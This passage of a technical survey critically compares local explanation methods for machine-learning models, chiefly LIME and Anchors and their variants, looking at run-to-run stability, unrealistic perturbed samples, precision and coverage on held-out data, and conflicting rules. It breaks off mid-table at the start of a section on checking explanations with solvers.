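Cosine similarities this close to 1 can still hide noticeable differences between two lists of weights. If the lists have the same overall size and a similarity of 0.98, the difference between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2, or 20% of that size. At 0.999 it is about 4%. The largest weights dominate the calculation, so smaller ones can change order or sign with little effect on the score.

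This variation between LIME runs limits how faithful the explanations can be, because the model does not change between runs. If two lists of weights differ by 20%, at least one must be off by 10% or more, whatever the right weights are. A user who runs LIME once cannot tell how far off that list is. The argument applies less well to Anchors, since several different rules can each be sufficient for the same prediction.

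Stable weights can still be wrong. On California Housing, a dataset of house prices, the similarity between runs was 0.999, but the surrogate's R² on generated neighbours was only 0.30. LIME had reliably found the best linear fit to a function that is not linear. Drawing more samples makes the runs converge on the weights that the theory predicts, including any artefacts of the kernel or the bins. In the 2023 study by Rahnama and colleagues, raising LIME's sample size from 5,000 to 7,000 made its explanations much less accurate on two datasets. They suggest that a larger sample widens the neighbourhood, which seems unlikely because the number of samples does not change the distribution they come from.

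Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also compared each explanation with those of the two most similar real inputs, which indicates how well an explanation can be reused on a similar case. The average cosine similarity was 0.98 on Ames Housing, another set of house prices, but 0.74 on Iris and 0.65 on Digits. By the calculation above, a similarity of 0.65 means that the neighbours' explanations differ from the input's own by more than 80% of the size of the weights. Random variation accounts for little of this difference, because the similarity between runs was at least 0.98 on all three datasets.

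### Replacing the linear surrogate

If the model curves near the input, a weighted sum cannot match it, however well LIME places its samples. Two recent variants therefore use a more flexible surrogate.

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) proposes HF-LIME, which builds its surrogate from hinge functions. A hinge such as max(0, age − 40) is zero up to age 40 and then rises in a straight line. Sums and products of hinges let the surrogate change slope at chosen points and represent interactions between features. HF-LIME also draws its samples directly around the explained input.

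HF-LIME was compared with LIME on five datasets (wine, diabetes, breast cancer, credit and liver disease) with a random forest, a neural network and naive Bayes. For each explained input, the error was the root mean squared difference between the surrogate's output and the model's probability on 50,000 newly generated samples. Averaged over all datasets, models and six kernel widths, HF-LIME's error was 65% lower than LIME's.

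Most of that gain comes from sampling around the input rather than from the hinges. LEMON, an earlier variant that samples as HF-LIME does but keeps the weighted sum, already cut LIME's error by 47%. HF-LIME's error was 32% lower than LEMON's, which is the fairer comparison for the surrogate. On the wine data at LIME's default width, the error fell from 0.12 with LEMON to 0.07 with HF-LIME for the random forest, from 0.27 to 0.20 for the neural network and from 0.30 to 0.25 for naive Bayes. For the neural network on breast cancer data at the same width, however, HF-LIME's error was higher, at 0.29 against LEMON's 0.23.

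The comparison with LIME also partly tests extrapolation. The test samples follow a normal distribution centred on the explained input, with a standard deviation equal to the kernel width in every column. For the 13 columns of the wine data, the default width is 2.7. If each column has a standard deviation of 1, a typical test wine differs from the explained one by more than three standard deviations in three or four columns. LIME's own samples follow the data and rarely differ that much. This probably explains why LIME's error on the breast cancer data reached 0.985 for the neural network, even though a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would be off by at most 0.5.

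LIME's error in these tests was usually lowest at the narrowest widths. This doesn't necessarily contradict the half-moons result, because Laugel and colleagues fitted LIME once and tested it at several distances, whereas Shrestha and colleagues refitted it for every width. Shrestha and colleagues also measured absolute error, which tends to be small in a tiny region simply because the model's output hardly varies there.

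HF-LIME reports a feature's importance by combining the coefficients of all the hinges that contain it, including hinges that are inactive at the explained input. For a person aged 30, the hinge max(0, age − 40) adds zero to the surrogate's output, yet its coefficient still counts towards the importance of age. The error is measured on the full set of hinges, and the shorter list of importances that the user sees may be less accurate.

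Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a neural decision tree instead. Each split in an ordinary tree sends the input left or right depending on whether a value is above a threshold. Their method first fits such a tree to LIME's samples, then replaces each hard threshold with a smooth transition and adjusts all the splits together by gradient descent. They measured R² on generated neighbours.

| Dataset | Weighted sum | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
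|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Covertype | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| California Housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames Housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The neural tree beat the weighted sum on seven of the eight datasets, and the average R² rose from 0.51 to 0.75. An ordinary tree provides nearly all of the gain on California Housing. The weighted sum is still the best surrogate on Ames Housing, where the model is close to linear around the explained inputs.

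The drawback is that explanations vary more between runs. On Digits, the similarity between runs fell from 0.98 to 0.82, which corresponds to a difference of about 60% between two lists of weights. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that this variation can increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. But a user would need a way to recognise that explanation among the others, and most users run the method only once.

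Both variants improve imitation on generated neighbours, but neither study checked its explanations against known reasoning or applied them to real new records. A high R² on generated neighbours doesn't guarantee that an explanation reflects the model's reasoning or holds for new records. Suppose a model outputs 5x₁ + x₂, and the two features vary independently with equal variance in the neighbourhood. The surrogate 5x₁ ignores x₂, but its R² is 25/26, or 0.96, the same as the neural tree's on California Housing. If the standard deviation of x₁ is only a tenth as large among next year's applicants, while x₂ varies as before, x₂ accounts for most of the variation in their scores and the surrogate's R² falls to 0.2.

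## Perturbed samples that differ from real data

LIME and Anchors explain a model using only its outputs on inputs they generate. Training shapes a model's outputs on real data but leaves its outputs on other inputs largely unconstrained. If the generated inputs are unlike real ones, an explanation can therefore describe behaviour that nobody intended and few users will encounter.

### How the samples become unrealistic

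Perturbing tabular data produces odd records when the columns depend on one another. *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Cinquini and Guidotti, 2022) gives the example of a 24-year-old with a high-school education whose loan application a bank rejects. LIME might attribute the rejection to the applicant's education, based partly on samples in which a 24-year-old has a PhD.

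Such people are rare but exist. Other perturbed samples can contradict themselves, as with the bank marketing records in *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022). Three columns record how often the bank has contacted a client before, how long ago, and with what result. If the first is zero, the second must be undefined and the third unknown. If the bank has never contacted 80% of its clients, an explainer that draws the three columns separately will produce contradictory values in 48% of its samples.

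LIME draws each column independently, so it can combine values that never occur together in real data. Anchors avoids this among the columns that a rule leaves free, but not between those columns and the ones the rule fixes. Among the bank's clients, for example, students are always unmarried and under 35, but Anchors would still test a rule that fixes "student" by running the model on married 50-year-old students.

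Deleting words from text often breaks the grammar. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad", which becomes "movie bad". Replacing words with others of the same part of speech preserves the grammar but can produce nonsense. For a model that answers questions about a photograph, Ribeiro and colleagues turned "What animal is featured in this picture?" into "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?", and the model answered "dog" to both.

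Anchors pastes other photographs over the patches outside a rule, which produces plainly unrealistic images. LIME's flat-coloured patches also look artificial, and their outlines can still reveal what was there. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight ways of choosing the fill colour for a photograph of a sticking plaster. None of them led LIME to identify the plaster as the most important patch.

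### Misleading weights and precision estimates

A LIME weight can reflect outputs that the model never gives on real inputs. Suppose two columns contain 0 or 1 and always match in real records. Two models both output 0.1 when the columns are 0 and 0.9 when they are 1. When the columns differ, the first model still outputs 0.1 or 0.9 according to the first column, while the second outputs 0 if only the first column is 1 and 1 if only the second column is. If LIME weights all four combinations equally, it gives the columns weights of 0.8 and 0 for the first model, and −0.1 and 0.9 for the second. The first column therefore appears to raise the first model's output and lower the second's, even though the models agree on every real record.

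A precision estimate can also fail on real inputs, because precision depends on the population of inputs used to measure it. The anchor for the question about the animal is the single word "What". The model almost always answered "dog" to sampled questions containing that word, but the samples were all variants of one sentence. The model answers "white" when asked "What color is the wall?" about the same photograph, so a reader who applied the rule to ordinary questions would soon make mistakes.

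A developer can also build a model that behaves differently on such samples than on real data, and so mislead the explainer.

### Realistic images

*GANchors* (David, Keane and Noh, 2019) replaced the pasted photographs with images from a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce new images that resemble a dataset. To test a rule, the method adjusts a random generated image until it roughly matches the patches the rule fixes, then pastes the original patches on top.

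In their main experiment, they explained a 99% accurate classifier of handwritten digits. They took one test image of each digit, cut it into 15 segments and ran each method three times.

| Samples | Precision | Segments in the anchor | Minutes per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted images | 0.982 | 4.2 | 0.08 |
| Generated digits | 0.987 | 1.87 | 4.46 |
| Generated digits, better starting points | 0.993 | 1.63 | 1.62 |

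Each method's precision is measured on its own samples, so the shorter anchors may not be a clear improvement. If a segment contains a curve found only in 2s, the generator has to draw a 2 around it. An accurate classifier will then label nearly every sample a 2, whichever pixels it relies on. The anchor therefore partly describes how people write digits. David and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the explanation, because a segment can enter the anchor just by being correlated with others. The same correlations should help the anchor hold on real digits, but they did not test this on held-out images.

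Realistic filling can restore what the explainer is meant to remove. Lindl and colleagues propose LILI, a version of LIME that fills removed patches with LaMa, a network trained to complete damaged pictures. In a photograph of three rose hips, LaMa redrew the fruit from traces left at the edges of the removed area. Enlarging that area by a few pixels solved the problem.

The Fréchet inception distance measures realism by comparing how an image-recognition network responds to two sets of images, and it is low when the responses are similar. Between 10,000 real photographs and 50,000 samples, the distance was 6.7 for LILI and 30.5 for ordinary LIME. It was 56.5 for LIME-G, which uses an older filling network, so filling in a patch is not necessarily more realistic than colouring it.

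The explanations improved much less than the samples. Lindl and colleagues cropped 100 photographs to the patches with the largest weights and gave lower, better scores to small crops that the classifier still recognised. LILI averaged −1.82 at the best of four settings, compared with −1.63 for LIME. This difference is equivalent to a crop about 17% smaller at the same confidence. LILI took 12 seconds per explanation, compared with LIME's four, and its rankings agreed slightly less between runs.

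### Links between columns

For tables, a user can forbid impossible records. The CLIME method of Shrotri and colleagues accepts logical constraints, such as "students are unmarried and under 35", and samples only records that satisfy them. It then fits a weighted sum as LIME does. For one bank client, the constraints replaced two of the five most important features, the number of earlier contacts and their outcome, with the current campaign and personal loans.

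The constraints barely changed fidelity. The surrogate and the model predicted the same class on an average of 90% of samples without the constraints and 89% with them, across 100 clients and ten random forests. These figures alone would give a user no reason to prefer the explanation based on possible records.

Restricting the samples to a narrower group had a much larger effect. When Shrotri and colleagues also limited them to clients whom the bank had never contacted, agreement rose to 98%. The three columns about earlier contact had often ranked among the top five features in the unconstrained explanations, but they cannot vary within this group and no longer appeared. On census data, agreement for men without a college degree rose from 68% to 98% when the samples were further limited to those with no information on capital gains or losses. The narrower explanations cover fewer people,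 and a surrogate can score well on a narrow group simply because the model gives nearly everyone in it the same prediction.

Cinquini and Guidotti's CALIME learns the links between columns from data instead. It infers which columns depend on which, changes only columns that depend on no others, and uses regression to update the rest. If age affects education, for example, a sample with a new age also gets a suitable level of education. The inference assumes that no hidden factor influences several columns at once. This assumption is doubtful for some of the data, such as several measurements of the same banknote, but samples can be plausible even if the inferred causes are wrong.

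CALIME was compared with LIME on random forests and neural networks. In the table below, "distance" is the average distance from a sample to the most similar real record.

| Dataset | Distance, LIME | Distance, CALIME | R², LIME | R², CALIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 0.188 | 0.085 | 0.657 | 0.661 |
| Red wine | 0.234 | 0.092 | 0.489 | 0.683 |
| Image segments | 0.608 | 0.487 | 0.398 | 0.453 |
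| Breast cancer | 0.340 | 0.298 | 0.650 | 0.726 |

CALIME's samples were closer to real data on all four datasets, but the fit did not reliably improve. On the banknote dataset, the distance to real data fell by more than half and R² hardly changed. The R² values are hard to compare because each method was tested on its own samples. When columns are correlated, the samples vary in fewer ways, so a weighted sum is less likely to be wrong.

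### Complete sentences

Mihaila and colleagues used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill the gaps left by removed words. The model wrote 20 versions of each text, half meant to keep the classifier's prediction and half meant to change it. They tested the method on 150 short texts by comparing the resulting word weights with the words human annotators had marked as important. The score is the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random weights would score 0.5.

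| Task | LIME | LIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.510 | 0.681 |
| Hate speech | 0.336 | 0.627 |
| Grammatical acceptability | 0.255 | 0.598 |

Deletion is a poor way to probe a grammar classifier because it creates new errors in almost every sample. But the scores measure agreement with people's judgements, and a classifier may rely on words that no person would mark. The method also favours agreement with people's judgements because it preferentially masks words likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words, and gives the language model a target label.

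LIME's scores are puzzling. Reversing its ranking on the grammar task would raise its score from 0.255 to 0.745, well above LIME-LLM's. A ranking this consistently wrong contains information about the marked words, and the sign of the weights may explain part of the gap.

### Samples closer to the input or the decision boundary

Many variants of LIME change its sampling for other reasons. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey, lists some that fit a distribution to the training data and others that exclude samples far from the input. *GLIME* also tries to make samples more local. With 20 patches and the default kernel width of 0.25, its formula for LIME's sample weights gives about 10⁻⁷⁰ for an image missing half its patches. The penalty on large coefficients then dominates the fit and pushes them towards zero.

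On 100 photographs, LIME's top 20 patches had a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.4 between runs, even with more than 2,000 samples, so two runs shared a little over half of those patches. *GLIME* reports stable explanations from two of its own versions after 200 to 400 samples. One adds random noise to the input, so it needs no fill colour. The other builds LIME's distance weights into the sampling, but at the default width its formula removes each patch with a probability of only one in nine million. Four hundred samples would then almost certainly all be copies of the original photograph, and runs that use identical samples agree whether or not the explanation is right.

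*ABLE* samples near the decision boundary. It adds a little noise to the input 150 times, and from each resulting point it searches for a small change that alters the model's prediction. It then searches from the altered point for a small change that restores the prediction. The two searches produce a pair of points on opposite sides of the boundary, and ABLE fits a logistic regression to all the pairs.

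Across six tabular datasets and three types of neural network, the best version of ABLE had an average R² of 0.91, compared with 0.61 for CALIME and 0.50 for both LIME and GLIME. However, ABLE was tested very close to the input, while each of the other methods was tested on its own samples. Three of the four versions of ABLE, including the best, use the model's gradients, so they do not treat it as a black box. The fourth, which only needs to query the model, averaged 0.83.

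ABLE's samples are not realistic either. Some of the datasets contain only categories, such as a mushroom's cap colour, which the software converts to numbers. Adding a little noise can produce a value between two colours, which no real record contains. A surrogate can evidently imitate a model well on impossible inputs, so high fidelity does not show that the samples were plausible.

CALIME did worse in the same tests than in its original evaluation. It had a higher R² than LIME for all three networks on breast cancer, mushroom and forest-cover data, but a lower one for all three on credit and census data. Its top five features also changed much more than LIME's when *ABLE* slightly altered the input, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.44 against 0.88. CALIME was designed for continuous columns, which may explain some of its poor results on the credit and census data. It took nearly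 a minute or more per explanation, while LIME took a fraction of a second.

### What unrealistic inputs reveal

A model's behaviour includes its response to unrealistic inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues found composite images that the network labelled "beagle" with more than 90% confidence, although the dog's head appeared underwater, in the sky or on a human body. They concluded that the network's "beagle" label does not require legs or a plausible setting, which a generator that produced only ordinary photographs of dogs could not have shown.

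A lender needs unrealistic samples to find out which of two matching columns its model uses, and users worried about misuse need them too. An applicant may falsely claim a PhD without giving a plausible age for one, and a clerk can enter a successful outcome for a client the bank never contacted. An explainer that excludes such contradictory records doesn't show how the model will respond to them. The samples should still resemble the errors or attacks the user expects. For example, a network whose prediction doesn't change when a random photograph is pasted around a dog's head may still fail when the picture is blurred.

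## Precision and coverage measured on held-out data

Testing on real records avoids unrealistic samples. A researcher can test an anchor on every held-out record that meets its conditions, but before testing a LIME explanation, the researcher has to decide which records a reader would apply its weights to.

### Simulated readers

In the 2018 Anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues measured precision and coverage with simulated readers, programs that apply an explanation mechanically. They used three tabular datasets: the adult census records, records of people released from prison (to predict rearrest), and loans from the Lending Club website (to predict default or late payment). They trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network on each dataset. They then explained each model's prediction for every record in a validation set and applied each explanation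 to the whole test set.

In the table below, "LIME everywhere" is a simulated reader who uses LIME's weights on every test record, however different it is from the explained one. "LIME tuned" is a simulated reader who uses them only when they give a confident prediction. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and model | Anchors, precision | Anchors, coverage | LIME everywhere, precision | LIME tuned, coverage |
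|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic | 95.6 | 10.7 | 81.0 | 21.6 |
| Adult, boosted trees | 96.2 | 9.7 | 81.0 | 20.2 |
| Adult, neural network | 95.6 | 7.6 | 79.6 | 17.3 |
| Recidivism, logistic | 95.8 | 6.8 | 76.6 | 17.3 |
| Recidivism, boosted trees | 94.8 | 4.8 | 71.7 | 2.6 |
| Recidivism, neural network | 93.4 | 1.1 | 65.7 | 1.5 |
| Lending, logistic | 99.7 | 28.6 | 80.2 | 12.2 |
| Lending, boosted trees | 99.3 | 28.4 | 79.9 | 9.1 |
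| Lending, neural network | 96.7 | 16.6 | 77.0 | 5.4 |

The anchors' average precision reached the 95% threshold in seven of the nine cases and narrowly missed it in the other two. The threshold applies to samples from D, so it didn't guarantee this precision on held-out data. For these tabular datasets, the difference between D and real data evidently matters little on average, probably because D copies the free columns from real rows. The experiment includes no text or images, where the samples look much less like real inputs.

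Anchors are more precise than LIME explanations but cover fewer records. On the adult data with logistic regression, an average anchor makes predictions for 107 of every 1,000 test records and gets about five of them wrong. A LIME explanation applied to all 1,000 gets 190 wrong. That 81% accuracy is still respectable for an explanation of one person's prediction applied to everybody. It fits the earlier finding that LIME's weights often describe the model as a whole better than the prediction they are meant to explain.

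### What the tuned threshold shows

The second LIME reader adds up the weights for a new record to get a probability and predicts only if that probability is above a cut-off. For each dataset and model, Ribeiro and colleagues set the cut-off so that LIME's average precision on the test set equalled that of the anchors. They also tried a cut-off on the distance from the explained record, which gave strictly worse results.

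At equal precision, LIME covered about twice as many records as anchors did in the adult dataset, but less than half as many in the loan dataset. On recidivism, it covered more for two models and less for the third, so it had higher coverage in five of the nine cases overall. LIME's weights therefore contain enough information to identify some reliable predictions on other records. The paper's summary that neither method clearly wins on coverage is accurate, but its comment that LIME cannot outperform anchors even with this help is too strong.

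However, readers could not choose the cut-off this way, because doing so requires the model's predictions on the test records, which are what they are trying to predict. A cut-off learned on one model would not carry over to another, since the values ranged from 67% to 91% and often differed greatly between models trained on the same dataset. Readers would also have to do the arithmetic for every record. The tuned coverage is better read as what LIME could achieve with an ideal cut-off than as what people would get from it.

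Coverage also means something slightly different for the two methods, because an anchor can predict only the label of the explained record. If the model's predictions are evenly split between two labels, an anchor with 95% precision can cover at most about 53% of records, since at least 95% of the records it covers must have that label. LIME's weighted sum can predict either label, so it has no such limit.

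### Reading several explanations

Users cover more of the data when they read more explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues measured test coverage for boosted trees on the adult and recidivism data as a simulated user saw more explanations at the same precision. Anchors did better than LIME when the explanations were chosen by submodular pick, which favours a set with large combined coverage, but neither method was clearly better when they were chosen at random.

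Ten anchors chosen this way covered about half of the recidivism test set, although the average anchor there covers only 4.8%. Ten average rules would cover 48% if they never overlapped and about 39% if they overlapped by chance, so the procedure must have found rules that were broader than average or overlapped less than they would by chance. The other half of the records fell outside all ten rules, so the reader would learn nothing about the model's predictions for them.

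*Nothing Else Matters*, the 2016 paper on the early version of Anchors, reported a clearer advantage for rules. Ribeiro and colleagues used boosted trees on the adult data and on hospital records, where the model predicts whether a patient will return within 30 days, later or never. The simulated LIME reader applied the weights to every test record within a chosen distance. The researchers varied that distance for LIME and the precision threshold for anchors. At every level of coverage, a single anchor was more precise than a single LIME explanation. The gap was larger on the hospital data, which has more columns, making distances less informative.

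They then set LIME's distance cut-off so that one explanation had an average precision of at least 95%, and increased the number of explanations. Anchors was more precise and covered more records throughout. But this comparison depends on a distance cut-off, and the 2018 experiment found that LIME worked better with a cut-off on its predicted probability.

Two anchors chosen by submodular pick covered 65% of the adult data and 81% of the hospital data. According to the paper, this setting favors the method because both models behave simply over much of the input space. Class imbalance may also have helped, since about 76% of people in the original adult data earn $50,000 or less. A rule that predicts the lower income can therefore be fairly precise even with no conditions. The 2018 paper describes its boosted trees as trained on balanced versions of the data, where such broad rules are harder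 to find.

### The price of a higher threshold

Raising the threshold τ makes anchors longer and reduces their coverage. *ReasonX* measured the effect on 100 adult records with a boosted-tree model. At a threshold of 0.80, the average anchor had 1.62 conditions and covered 23.4% of the data. Raising the threshold to 0.90 had little effect, with an average of 1.72 conditions and 22.5% coverage. Raising it further to 0.95 added nearly one more condition and reduced coverage to 17.4%.

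Measured precision rose much less than the threshold did, from 88.7% to 89.3% and then 93.0%. Moving from the loosest setting to the strictest raised precision by about four points and cut coverage by a quarter. Precision at the strictest setting averaged 93.0%, so some anchors missed their 95% target. The Anchors software estimated these figures without a separate test set, so they show the direction of the trade-off more reliably than its size on new records.

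Average coverage can hide many rules that are too narrow to be of much use. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) gives one anchor with a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.01, and another with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.37. Their average coverage, 0.19, is far from both. The average of 4.8% on the recidivism data could likewise come from rules that all cover about 5% of records, or from a set in which one rule in ten covers 40% and the rest cover less than 1%. In the second case, a person who asks for an explanation will usually get a rule that applies to hardly anyone else.

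*Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* (2020) reports medians, which are less sensitive than means to a few broad rules, for 200 test points on each of three public datasets. It found that anchors were precise but covered few points. The paper's own rules, derived from a tree with a linear model in each leaf, covered more points at lower precision.

### Comparisons with other rule explainers

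Several later methods are reported to produce broader rules at similar precision, but many of the comparisons measure coverage and precision on different populations. LORE, for example, generates artificial neighbours of the explained record with a genetic algorithm, fits a decision tree to the model's predictions on them, and extracts a rule from the tree. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), which introduced LORE, reports consistently higher coverage for its rules than for anchors, and about the same precision. Coverage is the share of the explained records that a rule applies to, while precision is the share of generated neighbours that it classifies correctly, so a rule could score well on both and still often be wrong about the real records it covers. In the comparison with linear model trees, LORE's rules fell between the other two methods on both measures,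 which suggests that their extra coverage does reduce precision somewhat.

*Interpretable Regional Descriptors* (2023) compares anchors with three other methods on training data and on generated samples, so it does not show how the rules perform on new records.

Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, measured precision and coverage on validation data. Their method explains models made of decision trees. It takes the trees' branches as candidate rules and selects among them with answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which the user states requirements and a solver finds solutions that meet them. They compared it with Anchors at a threshold of 0.95 and with a tool that computes sufficient reasons from the trees. Anchors ran out of memory on one of the 14 datasets, so the table gives averages over the other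 13.

| Model explained | Method | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | Anchors | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Single decision tree | Selected branches | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Single decision tree | Sufficient reasons | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Random forest | Anchors | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Random forest | Selected branches | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Random forest | Sufficient reasons | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| LightGBM | Anchors | 1.00 | 0.03 |
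| LightGBM | Selected branches | 0.90 | 0.46 |

For random forests, anchors were the best compromise. They covered as many records as the selected branches and were far more precise. They also covered almost three times as many records as the sufficient reasons, which were more precise by only a fraction of a point. For single trees, sufficient reasons, which are derived from the tree's structure rather than by sampling, were both more precise and broader than anchors.

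The result for LightGBM, a type of boosted-tree model, looks much worse for Anchors, but it is probably weak evidence about boosted trees in general. The average anchor had 142 conditions on the Taiwanese credit data, which has 23 columns, so the data must have been expanded into many more columns before it reached Anchors. For the random forest on the same data, the average was 1.57. Takemura and Inoue suggest that the search needed more specific rules to meet the precision guarantee. That may be so, but the 2018 experiment used the same guarantee with boosted trees, and its anchors still covered 9.7% of the adult test records, compared with 1% here. A problem in how the software encoded the data or queried the model seems at least as likely.

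The near-perfect precision in that row is also less impressive than it looks. Takemura and Inoue measured precision and coverage on 100 records per round of cross-validation, and on six of the 13 datasets the average coverage was 0.01, or one record in 100. If that record is the one being explained, the rule has 100% precision by definition and has not been tested on any other record.

On the adult data, the rules that *ReasonX* read off a single tree of depth three, with a required confidence of 0.95, had a precision of 0.979 and a coverage of 0.694. At the same setting, the anchors had a precision of 0.930 and a coverage of 0.174. But *ReasonX* returned a rule for only 70% of the inputs, and its averages exclude the rest. The excluded inputs are likely to be the difficult ones, because the tool returns no rule when its tree has low confidence or predicts a different class from the model.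 Counting each of them as zero coverage lowers the average to 0.49, still well above that of the anchors. Precision cannot be corrected in a similar way. Lowering the required confidence and using a deeper tree raised the share of answered inputs to 92%, with a precision of 0.967 and a coverage of 0.511.

This is good evidence that a few broad rules can describe most of a model's behavior on the adult data, as the 2016 experiment also found. It is weaker evidence about other datasets, because the comparison with Anchors covers only the adult data.

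*MAIRE* (2020), which presents another method for extracting rules, tested combined explanations on unseen records from the adult, abalone and German credit datasets, with a precision threshold of 0.95. Its rules reached their maximum coverage with fewer explanations than either anchors or LIME explanations chosen by submodular pick. LIME's precision fell the most as the number of explanations grew, which agrees with the 2016 result.

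Another approach turns LIME's weights into a rule that states the region where the explanation applies. Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025) do this in *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* for models that classify recordings such as heartbeats. They keep the most important time steps and look for a range of values at each one within which the prediction stays the same. These ranges form the rule's conditions. The researchers apply the same conversion to SHAP and measure the results on a separate test set.

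For one heartbeat recording, the anchor had two conditions, a confidence (the paper's counterpart to precision) of 0.90 and a coverage of 0.20. The rule from SHAP had 14 conditions, a confidence of 1.00 and a coverage of 0.02. The rule from LIME also had full confidence and low coverage. Converting a list of weights into a rule therefore shows where the weights apply, but in this case they applied to almost no other inputs. Across 43 datasets, anchors had the fewest conditions but not the highest confidence or coverage. The comparison is incomplete because Anchors was too slow to run on 42% of the datasets, and LIME and SHAP were too slow to run on more than a third.

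### Anchors with opposite predictions

Ribeiro and colleagues thought two anchors with opposite predictions were unlikely to apply to the same record. If this happened, they would alert the user, suggest further investigation and perhaps raise the precision threshold.

*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* nevertheless found conflicts in every case when it repeated the 2018 setup. Among pairs of rules with opposite predictions, the table gives the percentage that conflict.

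| Model | Recidivism | Lending | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.25 | 1.18 | 3.27 |
| Boosted trees | 0.31 | 2.47 | 4.03 |
| Neural network | 0.52 | 1.07 | 3.61 |
| Logistic regression | 7.81 | 9.38 | 7.86 |

Small percentages can still mean many conflicts. For the neural network on the adult data, 3.61% amounts to 3,212 pairs among 597 rules.

The study used a logic solver to check whether any possible record could satisfy both rules in an opposite pair, so these figures are not the chances that a real person meets two contradictory rules. The solver ruled out incompatible values within one column but did not account for links between columns. A rule for people who have never married and a rule for husbands would therefore count as overlapping, because the adult data records marital status and relationship in separate columns. Two rules with no column in common always overlap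 by this definition. So in every case, more than 90% of opposite pairs contain conditions on a shared column that no record can meet together.

The study does not refute the 2018 prediction, which was about test records. Refuting it would require counting the real records covered by anchors with opposite predictions. The study does show that a collection of anchors is not a consistent description of the model, so a user cannot combine the rules and expect them to agree on every input.

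*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* also suggests that better models have fewer conflicting anchors. The recidivism results fit this, since logistic regression had a test accuracy of 60% and the other models had 71% to 75%. On the lending data, however, conflicts ranged from 1.07% to 9.38% even though all four models had an accuracy between 82.5% and 83.6%. Rule breadth may explain part of the difference. In the 2018 experiment, logistic regression had the broadest anchors on all three datasets, and a broad rule has fewer conditions that could rule out an overlap.

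### Rare records and changing populations

A held-out test gives only a rough estimate of a rule's precision when the rule covers few records. Suppose the test set has 1,000 records and a rule covers 1.1% of them, the average for the neural network on recidivism. Even if the model gives all 11 records the label the rule predicts, the rule's true error rate could be as high as 24% at the 95% confidence level. With 107 records and no errors, the limit would be just under 3%. The published averages have less uncertainty because they pool many rules, but a user relies on one rule at a time.

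An anchor can also have high overall precision but fail on a small group. For example, suppose an anchor for loan applicants covers 950 employees and 50 self-employed people, and the model gives the anchor's label to 98% of the employees but only 38% of the self-employed. The anchor's precision is 95%, so it meets a 95% threshold. If self-employed people later make up half of the applicants it covers, its precision falls to 68%, even though neither the model nor the anchor has changed.

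Random splits of one dataset cannot reveal this kind of failure, because the test records come from the same population as the rest. In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) tested explanations across real population differences, using data from healthcare, criminal justice and education. They built explanations on one subgroup, such as patients from one county, and measured fidelity on another. Explanations from their own method, ROPE, stayed much more faithful on the second subgroup than those from LIME, SHAP and MUSE, which explains the model as a whole.

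ROPE chooses an explanation that holds up under the worst of a set of small changes to the data:

minimise over E: average over x of [ max over δ of loss(E(x + δ), f(x + δ)) ]

Here E is the explanation, f is the model, and δ is a change that alters a few features by a limited amount. If the resulting average error is at most ε, then changing any one feature within the limit moves the outputs of the explanation and the model by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average, one ε for the error before the change and one for the error after it. This helps detect explanations that use the wrong feature, such as "x₁ is zero or more" for a model that uses only the matching feature x₂. That explanation fails when δ changes only one of the two features.

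Lakkaraju and colleagues report that ROPE's fidelity on the original population was at least as high as that of the other methods, so the protection did not reduce accuracy in their tests. But ROPE requires querying the model on altered records, some of which may be unrealistic, and it protects only against the kinds of change that the user includes in δ. The relevant change is often unknown in advance.

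The comparison does not include Anchors, so it is unknown how much its rules degrade under real shifts. Their stated conditions offer only partial protection. If new applicants mostly fall outside a rule, its coverage drops and the reader can see that it no longer applies. But the new self-employed applicants in the example still satisfy every condition, so the reader cannot tell from the rule that its precision has fallen.

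Retraining the model causes a separate problem, because the old explanation describes a model no longer in use. *ReasonX* illustrates this with two decision trees trained on different halves of the Adult dataset. For the same person, the trees gave almost identical rules for predicting the lower income, but one required capital gains of at most $5,095.50 and the other at most $5,119, so someone with gains of $5,100 would meet that condition only in the second rule.

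## Exact checks over every possible input

Any test on sampled or held-out records can miss exceptions. Researchers can avoid this by writing the model as a logical formula and giving it to a solver, a program that either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. This method requires the model's weights and thresholds, so it doesn't work when the model is a black box. Researchers have mainly used it to check explanations from black-box methods.

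### Writing a model as a formula

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* gives a small example in which a model sorts animals from the Zoo dataset into seven classes. The model is a set of boosted trees, one per class, each with a single yes-or-no test. Each tree scores its class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

| Class | Test | Score if yes | Score if no |
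|---|---|---|---|
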